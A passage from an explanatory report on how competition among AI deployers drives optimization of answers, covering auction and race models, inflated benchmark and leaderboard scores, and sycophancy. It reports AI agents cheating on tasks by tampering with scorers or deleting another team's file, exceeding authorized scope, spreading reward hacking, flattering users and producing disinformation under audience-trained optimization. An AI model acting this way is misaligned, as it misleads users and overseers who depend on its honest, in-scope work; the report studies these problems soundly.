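Because the payment doesn't depend on the winner's own price, a deployer has no reason to inflate that price. An extra sample raises the payment only by the value of the quality it adds. Every deployer therefore does best by choosing the amount of computation that maximizes quality minus cost and bidding its true cost. The price of anarchy is then exactly 1. In an extended version, the platform checks the delivered quality and bases the payment on the result, so exaggerating quality in the bid doesn't help either.

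The table compares the two arrangements, with money amounts in thousandths of a dollar per query. The computation level is the number of samples for best-of-N and a step on the five-step scale for reasoning models.

| Arrangement | Computation level | Price | Value to the user | Deployer's profit | Total benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N, ordinary market | 16 | 1.2 | 5.5 | 0.25 | 5.8 |
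| Best-of-N, auction | 2 | 0.32 | 7.1 | 0.18 | 7.3 |
| Reasoning, ordinary market | 4 | 0.18 | 7.1 | 0.04 | 7.1 |
| Reasoning, auction | 4 | 0.30 | 7.3 | 0.12 | 7.4 |

In the best-of-N market, the auction cut samples from 16 to 2, and users gained 29% in value. Deployers lost 28% of their profit, which could make them reluctant to join, but in the reasoning market their profit tripled. Artola Velasco and colleagues suggest that deployers might follow users to such a platform, but warn that rivals could collude in their bids. The auction also requires a trustworthy measure of quality, which is available for word problems but much harder to get for open-ended advice. If the platform measured quality with a faulty reward model, the auction would reward deployers for exploiting the model's errors.

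Two assumptions limit what the model can show about unsafe optimization. The first is that quality never falls as computation increases, so the model has no hacking threshold, and the harm in the simulated market is wasted money. The second is that deployers earn more per answer when they use more computation.

Dropping the assumption about quality makes the problem worse. Suppose a leading deployer reaches 90% accuracy with 16 samples but only 85% with 64, because it has passed the hacking threshold. Each sample costs the deployer 0.8 cents and sells for 1 cent, and each percentage point of accuracy is worth 2 cents to the user. After paying, the user gains $1.64 from 16 samples and $1.06 from 64. If the best competing offer is worth $1.00, the leader keeps the customer either way and earns four times as much with 64 samples. It therefore passes the threshold even though the customer can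 see that the answers are getting worse. A leader free to set any price would do better to stay at 16 samples and charge nearly 80 cents for them. The waste arises because the leader can profit from its advantage only by selling more computation.

Flat subscriptions reverse the incentive because the fee stays the same however many samples the deployer draws. Each extra sample reduces profit unless it attracts or keeps customers, so a leader with a comfortable advantage would cut N to save money. Artola Velasco and colleagues cite related research on deployers who secretly substitute cheaper models, a more extreme way to save.

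A flat fee removes the reward for selling unnecessary samples, but competition can still push N up because a deployer gains by beating its rival. Suppose the fee works out to 2 cents per query, market share is still M/(M+N), and a deployer draws samples only for the customers it serves. Its profit is then M/(M+N) × (V − cM), and two equal rivals settle at V/(3c) samples each. That is 33 samples if each costs 0.02 cents and 333 if each costs 0.002 cents, slightly more than in the contest where both deployers answer every query.

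### More rivals and better-informed rivals

Whether more rivals make each deployer optimize harder depends on whether deployers pay for answers that lose. If every deployer answers every query, as in the original contest, each one optimizes less as rivals are added, because a fifth of the market is worth less effort than half. At 0.02 cents per sample, Corchón's formula gives 25 samples each for two deployers and 16 each for five. If deployers pay only for the queries they serve, more rivals make each one optimize harder. The equilibrium number of samples per deployer is then (n−1)V/((2n−1)c), which rises from 33 for two deployers to 44 for five and approaches 50 as the number of rivals grows.

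*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a well-known model of races to build powerful AI, in which a team's risk-taking also harms it only if it wins. Each team has a capability between 0 and µ (unrelated to the exponent above) and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its project then succeeds with probability s and ends in disaster otherwise. Enmity measures how much a team minds a rival's success, from 0 if the team doesn't care who succeeds to 1 if a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

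If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, the equilibrium safety level is µ/(enmity × n), capped at 1. The reasoning resembles the flat-fee case. Cutting safety slightly raises a team's chance of winning by the same amount however many teams there are, but the extra risk matters only if that team wins, which happens with probability 1/n. Each team is therefore more willing to take risks when there are more teams.

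The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster under two sets of conditions. In the first two columns, capability matters little compared with risk-taking (µ = 2) and enmity is at its maximum. In the last two, capability matters more (µ = 5) and enmity is 0.5.

| What teams know | Fierce race, 2 teams | Fierce race, 5 teams | Milder race, 2 teams | Milder race, 5 teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
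| No capabilities | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Their own capability | 33% | 67% | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 9.7% | 21.9% |

Adding teams usually increases the danger, but it can reduce it when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal. In that case, only weak teams take risks. With five teams, the strongest is less likely to be weak, so the chance of disaster falls from 3.0% to 1.3%.

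In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when everyone's capability is public, the leading team's safety level is its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. A close second place therefore forces the leader to take risks. For language models, a much better base model would let a deployer keep N low without losing many customers. Deployers can see how large that advantage is from public rankings, and a deployer with a rival just behind has a reason to raise N. But when capability and enmity are both low in the model, teams that know everyone's capability can be safer than teams that know only their own.

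The race model differs from language model deployment in two ways. Teams in the model race only once, and any disaster for the winner is final. Deployers compete on every query, so one who finds that 250 samples produce bad answers can return to 12 the same day. Teams in the model also know exactly how much risk they are taking, whereas a deployer may pass the hacking threshold without realizing it.

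## Benchmarks and leaderboards as a source of pressure

Customers can compare the published scores of two rival products instead of running hundreds of prompts through each. Developers have some control over those scores. They have reported results from much stronger optimization than they used in the products they were selling at the time, and they have tested many versions of a model on a leaderboard before releasing one.

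### Benchmark scores from parallel attempts

In February 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 84.8% on the GPQA science questions. Anthropic's *Claude's extended thinking* (2025) reports that this result took as much computation as 256 independent samples, a learned scoring model to select the answer, and a reasoning budget of up to 64,000 tokens. According to the announcement, this setting "isn't available in our newly-deployed model", the version customers could buy. xAI's competing model, Grok 3, scored 84.6% on the same test with a majority vote over 64 samples, according to Weights & Biases' *Evaluating Claude 3.7 Sonnet*.

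Cost probably explains much of the gap between the test and the product. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude 4* lists its Sonnet models at $15 per million output tokens, so 256 samples of 64,000 tokens each would cost about $246 per question. Running all 198 questions of GPQA Diamond this way would cost less than $50,000, which is affordable for a product launch, but hardly any customer would pay $246 for an everyday answer. Benchmarks can therefore reward drawing many more samples per question than competition for ordinary queries would.

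Several announcements give directly comparable results for a single attempt and a parallel setting. The last column shows the share of single-attempt failures that the parallel setting eliminated.

| Model | Test | One attempt | Parallel setting | Failures eliminated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 61.3% | 80.0% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4 | SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 72.5% | 79.4% | 25% |
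| Claude Sonnet 4 | SWE-bench Verified | 72.7% | 80.2% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | SWE-bench Verified | 77.2% | 82.0% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 88.8% | 91.9% | 28% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | BrowseComp (web research) | 90.4% | 92.2% | 19% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | SEC-Bench Pro (software security) | 71.2% | 74.3% | 11% |

The two AIME scores come from R&D World, and *Budget for Reasoning to the Token* identifies the higher one as the result with parallel sampling. Even with parallel sampling, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below OpenAI's o1 (83.3%) and o3-mini (87.3%).

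Anthropic used the same procedure to produce SWE-bench results for Claude Sonnet 4.5 as for the Claude 4 models. It sampled several attempts in parallel, discarded those that broke the software's visible tests, and used a scoring model to choose among the rest. Neither announcement gives the number of attempts. Hidden tests then graded the chosen repair, so the gains from this procedure are real for anyone who uses the same setting. But customers can be misled if they compare scores from different settings. With parallel attempts, Sonnet 4 scored three points higher than its successor, Sonnet 4.5, did with a single attempt.

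Better models soon brought larger gains than selection had. Steel.dev, which collects benchmark results, lists Claude Opus 4.7 at 87.6% on SWE-bench Verified and Claude Mythos at 93.9%, although test settings can differ between entries.

By July 2026, a parallel setting was also on sale. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) introduced "ultra", which runs four agents (copies of the model that work through a task in steps) in parallel by default. It produced the GPT-5.6 scores in the table's "Parallel setting" column. Pro and Enterprise subscribers could use ultra in ChatGPT Work, and in the coding tool Codex it was also available on the cheaper Plus plan. The announcement also charts runs with 16 agents on two of the tests.

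According to OpenAI's guide for builders, Ultra has a primary agent that divides the task, delegates the parts and combines the results. This is not best-of-N, since four agents may do one large job together instead of producing four candidates for a reward model to choose from. The number of agents measures computation, but not how strongly the system selects for a high score.

GPT-5.6 would have ranked first among the listed models on both Terminal-Bench and BrowseComp without the parallel setting. The best score listed for another company's model was 88% on each benchmark, and a single GPT-5.6 agent exceeded it. But the announcement's main text attributes the 92.2% score on BrowseComp to "GPT‑5.6 Sol", and only the table shows that it came from ultra, the parallel setting. A customer who buys the ordinary setting should expect the single-agent score of 90.4%.

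### Choosing the best of many models

A developer can also optimize a score by choosing among whole models. Chatbot Arena (now Arena) is a leaderboard where anyone can enter a prompt, compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. It converts the votes into ratings similar to Elo ratings, using a statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, writes that investors now judge billions of dollars of investment by these scores.

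*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data from about two million Arena votes on 243 models from 42 providers, covering January 2024 to April 2025. It found that some developers tested several private versions of a model and published only the score of the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 private variants in the month before it released Llama 4, and another 16 on the Arena's separate image leaderboard. Google had ten private variants on the main leaderboard between January and March 2025, the small company Reka had one, and academic laboratories had none. Some of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

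A developer that trains N variants, has Arena voters score them, and releases the one with the highest score is applying best-of-N to models instead of answers. The winner's curse applies here too, because a rating from a limited number of votes is partly luck. If two developers' variants are equally good on average, the M/(M+N) rule gives a developer that tests 27 variants a 27 in 28 chance of outranking one that tests a single variant.

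It makes financial sense to use a larger N when choosing among model variants than when choosing among individual answers. Each extra answer adds to the cost of every query, while a developer pays for an extra variant only once and can benefit from the higher ranking for months.

### How much the selection inflated scores

Singh and colleagues estimated the inflation with a simulation. One passage of the paper puts the gain at about 50 points for 20 variants, and another puts it at about 100 points for ten. If the ratings are normally distributed, these figures imply standard deviations among the variants of about 27 and 65 points.

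Arena objected that the researchers had chosen the spread arbitrarily. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The best of 50 normal draws is on average 2.25 standard deviations above the mean, so this estimate implies a standard deviation of only about 5 points. The two sides agree that choosing the maximum raises the score and disagree mainly about how widely the scores vary.

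Singh and colleagues also submitted two identical copies of a model, Aya-Vision-8B, to the real leaderboard. The copies received 1,052 and 1,069 points, and four other models ranked between them. Arena replied that the confidence intervals overlapped, so the difference was ordinary statistical noise. That is correct, but a developer who publishes only the higher score benefits from this noise. Each rating had a margin of about 20 points either way, which means a standard deviation of about 10 if these were 95% intervals. Choosing the best of 27 identical copies would then add about 20 points on average.

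Two different versions of Aya-Vision-32B received 1,059 and 1,097 points, with nine models between them. The gap is a little over twice its standard error, so voters probably did prefer one version to the other. If so, part of the gain from choosing the better version is real, and Arena argues that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model.

New votes gradually remove the part of a score that was luck. If Arena pools old and new votes equally, a score that was 11 points too high after 3,000 votes will be 5.5 points too high after 6,000 and about one point too high after 30,000. But a launch attracts the most attention in its first days, before many new votes have arrived.

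Arena announced that it would state explicitly that any provider may test multiple variants, and that it would mark the models it retires. If a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, Arena would also label the released model's score "provisional" until the model had received 2,000 votes after release. This rule would have covered Meta's 27 variants, but a developer who tests exactly ten would avoid the label. Singh and colleagues propose stricter reporting rules, among other remedies.

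The selected variant does not always reach customers. Singh and colleagues note that nothing guaranteed that the leaderboard version matched the one offered through a company's API, and cite press coverage of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. If the versions differ, the optimization misleads buyers but does not change the answers they receive. Any bad habit that appealed to voters reaches every user if the versions are the same.

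### What the judges reward

Collecting more votes cannot correct a preference that all the voters share. If voters prefer long, neatly formatted or confident answers even when those answers are no more accurate, a developer who optimizes for votes will build models that give more of them.

*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) measured how length affects scores on AlpacaEval, which uses a language model as the judge. The same version of GPT-4 won 22.9% of comparisons against the standard answers when instructed to be concise, and 64.3% when instructed to give more detail. The paper's correction estimates how strongly the judge responds to length, then predicts the win rate for answers of equal length. This narrowed the range to between 41.9% and 51.6%.

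In 2024, Chatbot Arena's operators introduced a similar correction for human votes, called style control. They added the length of each answer and its numbers of headings, lists and bold passages to the statistical model behind the ratings. Length had by far the largest effect. With the correction, the smaller models GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell in the ranking, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose.

Such corrections cover only the features someone has chosen to count, and neither of these two measures a confident tone, for example. They can also discount real quality, since a longer answer is sometimes better because it explains more.

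A simple model shows why even a modest bias toward length matters in competition. Suppose that quality and length vary independently and that the judge gives length half as much weight as quality. Two deployers each draw 16 answers. The first returns the one with the highest quality, and its rival returns the one the judge would rate highest. The judge prefers the rival's answer about 58% of the time, although a reader who ignored length would prefer the first deployer's answer just as often. The rival can therefore win more often without drawing more answers, as long as its reward model shares the judge's bias.

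If both deployers copy the judge, raising N makes the answers both better and longer. With 16 samples, the returned answer is 1.6 standard deviations above average in quality and 0.8 in length, rising to 2.5 and 1.3 with 256 samples. This kind of length bias wastes readers' time, but quality keeps rising unless very long answers are worse.

Developers can also use leaderboard data to learn what the judges like. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all Arena data. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a training mixture from zero to 70%, the win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the benefits on other tasks were limited. Arena objected that the result does not carry over directly to human votes, because ArenaHard has just 500 prompts and uses a language model as its judge. The experiment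 is still evidence that a developer can double its win rate under one judge without a comparable improvement elsewhere.

### A high-ranking model that rarely cheats

Recent tests by the security company Gray Swan suggest that benchmark pressure does not always reward exploiting errors in the score, since one of the strongest models available cheated least often. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, cheated in 0.8% of runs, the lowest rate of the 20 models tested. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) reports that Astra beat Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, at 5% of the cost.

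Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, lists results for other models.

| Model or group | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Google's Gemini 4 models | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

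Cheating here includes tampering with the scorer and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In one case, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using. Faisal notes that the margins of error are wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5), so the order of the best models is uncertain. The margins are still far too small to explain the difference between 0.8% and 62.8%. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself but also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

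These results show that a model can score highly without frequent cheating, and that some weaker models cheat much more. A developer may gain from reliability, because an agent that deletes other teams' files is hard to sell. OpenAI now advertises reliability alongside capability. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of the previous model, reports near-perfect scores on several difficult benchmarks and the results of a test of whether models exceed their authorized scope. GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded its scope in 48% of cases without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in none.

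But the comparison is between models that were trained differently, so it cannot show what happens when a deployer optimizes the same model harder. If GPT-6.2 Astra had the same 0.8% chance of cheating on every task, and a faulty scorer always ranked cheating attempts highest, best-of-64 would return a cheating attempt 40% of the time. If all the cheating instead occurred in 20% of runs of one of the 25 scenarios, best-of-64 would return a cheating attempt almost every time in that scenario but only 4% of the time overall. A low rate in single runs is therefore not enough to predict how selection would change the rate of cheating. A scorer that detects cheating would lower it.

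The rate also depends on the test. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites the evaluation organisation METR's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts on an early set of programming tasks. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports more unauthorized activity from GPT-6 Astra in pre-release tests than from earlier OpenAI models, in contrast to OpenAI's own result.

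Agents may cheat more when they work together than when they work alone. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate's cheat, and 94% cheated if that cheat had been accepted, compared with 34% if an AI reviewer had rejected it. Cheating also carried over to a new problem with no record of earlier work, where 70% of agents that had previously seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. A deployer who raises a benchmark score by running several agents that share their work could therefore increase cheating even without selecting more strongly among finished answers.

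## User preference as a source of pressure

Deployers also learn what their own users prefer from ratings, choices between versions of a product, and whether users return. Selecting for users' approval improves answers as long as users prefer the better ones. The best-documented exception is sycophancy, a language model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them when an honest answer would not. If users reward sycophancy, a deployer can win customers with answers optimized past the hacking threshold.

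### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models on a weighted mix of reward signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. In April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to the use of memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

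Before the launch, the update generally did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations and in an A/B test, in which a small number of users try a new version and the company looks at their ratings, choices and usage. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' doubts and released the update.

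The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article about the episode, reports that users complained the model had become obsequious. The model also fuelled users' anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the behaviour did not meet its expectations. That night it changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

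The episode provides some evidence for both sides of the argument about competition. Short-term user approval favored a worse model, and OpenAI shipped it. Public reaction then helped reverse the decision within days, even though test users had liked the update. But the flattery was unusually easy to notice, and a milder version might have stayed in use. OpenAI's accounts don't report whether the update gained or lost users, so the withdrawal is not evidence that customers were leaving.

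A deployer can make a model more flattering by changing the proxy, even at a fixed optimization strength, and OpenAI didn't attribute the problem to optimizing harder. Suppose 20% of the base model's answers are flattering. The main signal scores them 1 point lower than honest answers, and the thumbs signal scores them 1.5 points higher. If the thumbs signal has half the weight of the main one, flattering answers score 0.25 points lower overall, and a tilt with λ = 5 cuts their share to 7%. If the two signals have equal weight, flattering answers score 0.5 points higher, and the same tilt raises their share to 75%.

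### Experiments on whether people prefer flattery

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 language models and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In a set of online forum disputes in which the community had judged the user to be in the wrong, the models sided with the user 51% of the time.

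They then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in total. In two, participants imagined themselves in such a dispute and read a reply that either endorsed or criticized their behaviour. In the third, they discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. The table shows how much the flattering version changed participants' answers, in points on a seven-point scale.

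| Experiment | Participants | Quality of the reply | Likelihood of returning | Belief in being right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with a warm or neutral tone | 804 | +0.64 | +0.83 | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined dispute, with a reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +0.90 | +0.96 | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Live chat about a real dispute | 800 | +0.46 | +0.61 | +1.03 | −0.49 |

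People preferred the replies that made them less willing to repair a relationship. They also trusted the flattering chatbot 6% to 9% more in the live chat and in the experiment that varied tone. Knowing that models flatter may not help much. Dan Jurafsky, the senior author, told Stanford University (2026) that users are aware of the flattery. Participants still frequently described the flattering models as objective or fair.

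The comparison exaggerates the appeal of flattery, because the alternative was a chatbot that disapproved of the user. Participants may have disliked the criticism more than they liked the praise. They also reported only that they intended to return.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, addressed the first problem by adding a neutral chatbot that presented several perspectives. In one of their five studies, 500 people each had short conversations with unlabeled flattering, neutral and challenging chatbots, in random order. When asked which one they would most like to continue talking to, 54.6% chose the flattering one. They were more likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice.

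Winning 54.6% of users against two rivals is a large advantage for a change that costs the deployer nothing per query. Under the best-shot rule, M/(M+N), extended to three deployers, a deployer would have to draw about 2.4 times as many samples as each of two equal rivals to win that share. Still, 45% of participants chose one of the other two chatbots, so a deployer could also attract customers with a more candid product.

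OpenAI may find it hard to solve the problem by giving users more choice. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its shorter account of the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI announced plans to let users choose from several default personalities. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude from their results that such options are unlikely to be enough, because most users would choose the flattering one.

### When even weak selection makes answers more sycophantic

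A preference for flattery affects selection only if the reward model learns it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out what happens if it does. Let p be the share of the base model's answers to a prompt that endorse the user's false belief, and let the reward gap be the average score of those answers minus the average score of the others. The share of sycophantic answers then follows the same slope formula that Xiao and colleagues used for accuracy. For a weak tilt, it rises by approximately

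λ × p × (1 − p) × reward gap.

If the gap is positive, even the smallest increase in λ above zero makes sycophancy more common. The average answer may still improve, because the same reward model may also score accurate, clear answers higher.

Best-of-N sampling has a similar effect. Suppose that 30% of the base model's answers are sycophantic, and that the reward model prefers a sycophantic answer to an honest one 60% of the time. Best-of-2 then returns a sycophantic answer 34% of the time. If both kinds of answer have normally distributed scores with the same spread, the share rises to about 44% with 16 samples and about 50% with 64. Drawing fewer samples limits the increase, but the share still ends up higher than in the base model.

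Shapira and colleagues report that such reward gaps were common in their experiments, and that behaviour shifted in every configuration they considered. Traits other than flattery have this problem too. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), a study of answers to clinical cases, found that answers that won pairwise comparisons were longer and tended to do worse on safety-critical criteria.

Some reward models pass on users' preferences less directly. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma and others tested the preference model used for Claude 2, a reward model trained on people's choices between answers. Best-of-N sampling, which selects the highest-scoring of N answers, gave more sycophantic answers with this model than with a version of it prompted to favour truthfulness. Even so, one type of sycophancy, changing a factual answer to suit the user's stated belief,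 became less common under selection.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied answers that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit such answers, drew 32 answers to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and selected among them with a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. As the preference model chose from more answers, the share of potentially distorting answers among those it selected neither rose nor fell substantially. The grader used to identify distorting answers was noisy, which may have hidden a small effect.

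This result differs from what Sharma and colleagues found in users' own ratings. In more than 500,000 rated interactions with Claude, users gave a thumbs-up to the potentially distorting ones more often than average. A deployer can therefore use human preferences without copying all of their errors, but it can't rely on selection with an ordinary preference model to remove those errors.

### Two candidates and a simulated audience

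*Moloch's Bargain* tested competition for customers, voters and social media users under very mild selection pressure. El and Zou used two models with 8 billion parameters each, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For each product, candidate or news story, the model wrote two messages. GPT-4o-mini simulated twenty audience members from short biographies, each of whom chose one message, and the researchers trained the model on the majority's choice. A second method also trained it to predict the audience's comments. El and Zou instructed the models to stay faithful to the facts.

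The table shows how often GPT-4o, acting as a checker, flagged messages about 1,024 new items in each market.

| Behaviour | Qwen before training | Qwen, choices only | Qwen, choices and comments | Llama before training | Llama, choices only | Llama, choices and comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | 0.91% | 1.43% | 1.27% | 2.28% | 2.41% | 2.60% |
| Disinformation in elections | 5.70% | 6.97% | 7.23% | 5.08% | 6.41% | 6.41% |
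| Populist rhetoric in elections | 26.69% | 30.01% | 29.87% | 23.02% | 24.45% | 24.97% |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% |
| Encouraging unsafe acts on social media | 1.60% | 1.69% | 1.86% | 0.98% | 1.24% | 1.37% |

The 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media is for Qwen, whose rate rose from 1.66% to 4.79%, or from about 17 posts to about 49. Llama's rate on the same task fell by more than a quarter, although its posts also became more popular. The rate rose under both training methods in the other nine combinations of model and behaviour.

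The headline gains are percentage points above a 50% win rate against the untrained model, not percentage increases in sales or votes. For sales and elections, the headline figures also pair a gain from one training run with a harm from another. In the run that raised Llama's sales win rate by 6.3 points, misrepresentation rose by 5.7%, not the 14.0% quoted alongside that gain.

The checks were also narrow. The disinformation check flagged any number or quantitative claim that did not appear in the source. It flagged one post for giving a bombing's death toll as 80 when the article had reported at least 78. That is an error, but a smaller one than "disinformation" suggests. The check also could not detect falsehoods that did not involve numbers.

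El and Zou repeated the experiment with audience members described only by age, sex, education, income and place of residence. The competitive gains were similar or larger. On average, misrepresentation rose by 18.0% and populist rhetoric by 19.3%. But election disinformation did not change on average and encouragement of unsafe acts fell slightly, so the harm depends partly on what the audience likes.

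Real people also preferred the optimized sales pitches, choosing the trained Llama model's pitch over the untrained model's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). The statistical test treats these choices as independent, but they came from only 38 participants judging 49 products, so the result is less certain than the published p-value of 0.00016 implies. The participants also had no product to compare with the description.

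Deception can explain only a small part of that gain. In the run that produced these pitches, misrepresentation rose by about 0.3 percentage points, while the win rate against the untrained model rose by about 6 points in both the simulation and the human test. Most of the extra wins must have come from pitches that the checker did not flag, which may have won because they were livelier or better written. If so, a deployer could reject the misleading pitches and keep most of the advantage. The extra deception may have been mostly a by-product, since competition rewarded the pitches as a whole.

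Misbehaviour usually rose even though each choice was between only two messages, because the audience's choices favoured it or something that accompanied it. A deployer who chose the better of two answers (N = 2) for safety would therefore still have increased misbehaviour in most of these cases. Qwen's disinformation on social media nearly tripled, so training may have increased it more than choosing between two answers would have, although the counts are too small to rule out chance.

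### Harm that users notice late or never

El and Zou point out that real users, unlike simulated audiences, can draw on outside knowledge and penalize fabricated claims. But they may do so long after the deployer has chosen its settings. Suppose a more flattering model immediately brings in 5% more users, then drives away 1% of its users each month from the seventh month on. A two-week test would show only the gain, and the deployer would stay ahead until about the eleventh month, while a cautious rival lost customers to it.

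Sharma and colleagues found that users' approval falls when they recognize the harm. Some users had sent personal messages written by Claude and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Conversations with signs of such regret received far fewer thumbs-up ratings than average. When users had adopted a false belief and showed no sign of doubting it, the share of thumbs-up ratings was still above average, so feedback rewarded harm that users hadn't noticed.

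These ratings cover whole conversations, so they can't show how the same users would have rated a different answer. Severe cases were also rare. The most common kind occurred in fewer than one in a thousand of the 1.5 million Claude conversations in the main analysis.

In the largest study by Ibrahim and colleagues, flattery continued to appeal to users over three weeks. The researchers assigned 1,364 people to a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations with it about personal problems. Users of the flattering chatbot consistently found the conversations more helpful than users of the other chatbots did, and they felt increasingly understood.

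Over the same period, users of the flattering chatbot were less satisfied with their real social lives than users of the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale). The flattering chatbot also narrowed the gap between how inclined they were to ask a chatbot for advice and how inclined they were to ask friends and family, by 0.37 points. Both effects are small, at about a fifth of a standard deviation. They could matter across hundreds of millions of users, but an individual would hardly notice them or have reason to blame the chatbot.

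After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI announced a plan to give long-term user satisfaction much more weight. This would help where users eventually discover that an answer misled them. It would help less where the harm appears in another part of their lives, because they may remain satisfied with the chatbot. OpenAI's other change, allowing concerns about a model's behaviour to block a launch even when A/B tests look good, doesn't depend on users noticing the harm.

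### Business customers who measure results

A company that buys language model answers can often check them against results. A software firm can count failed programs, and a support department can count repeat calls. Such buyers notice some errors that a pleasant conversation would hide, and they have a financial reason to switch to a deployer with fewer of them. This pushes deployers to reduce flattery whenever agreeing with the user leads to a failure the buyer measures.

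Business customers who measure outcomes may still measure the wrong one. A retailer might count only sales, as in El and Zou's sales experiment. In the run that they tested on people, the trained model won about 6 more comparisons per 100 pitches, and about 0.3 more pitches per 100 were misleading. The training would remain profitable unless each additional misleading pitch cost the retailer at least as much as about 18 sales bring in. Refunds, lost trust or a penalty for deceptive advertising could cost that much, but only if buyers or regulators discover the deception.

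The incentive is weaker still when the harm falls on people who are not customers. A campaign can measure votes and a publisher can measure engagement, but the public suffers most of the harm from false claims. El and Zou note that organizations may be held accountable for such harm only when a court finds them liable. A model provider can refuse some of this work. When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, the service rejected the election task as unsafe but accepted the sales and social media tasks.

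## How training makes strong optimization cheap to deploy

Best-of-64 generates 64 answers for every one that a user sees, so computing costs limit how many answers a deployer can generate. A deployer can remove this limit by training the model until a single answer scores about as well as the best of 64 from the original model. The deployer pays for the training once, and each later answer costs no more than a single answer from the original model.

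### Distilling best-of-N into the model

Distillation trains a model to produce in one attempt the output of a procedure that needs more compute. The target here is the best-of-N distribution, which multiplies the base model's probability of each answer by N × x^(N−1), where x is the answer's proxy percentile. A model that matched this target exactly would win N/(N+1) of comparisons with the base model using a single sample. For N = 8, it would win 88.9% of comparisons, at a KL divergence of 1.2 nats from the base model.

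Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, distil best-of-8 in three steps.

1. The base model writes eight answers to each training prompt. A reward model ranks them, and the software keeps the best and the worst.
2. One part of the loss trains the model to make the best answer more probable.
3. The other part compares the probabilities of the best and worst answers. Under exact best-of-N, the logarithm of their ratio exceeds the base model's by an average of (N−1) × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(N−1)), or 18.2 nats for N = 8. The loss penalizes the squared distance from this value.

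Training the model only to imitate the best answers improved it marginally. Training it only on the comparison let it lower the probability of both answers, and it tended to make very long answers more likely instead. When training combined both, single answers from a 2.8-billion-parameter model beat those from its earlier version around 85% of the time. The reward model that ranked the training answers also scored this test, so the figure measures proxy reward.

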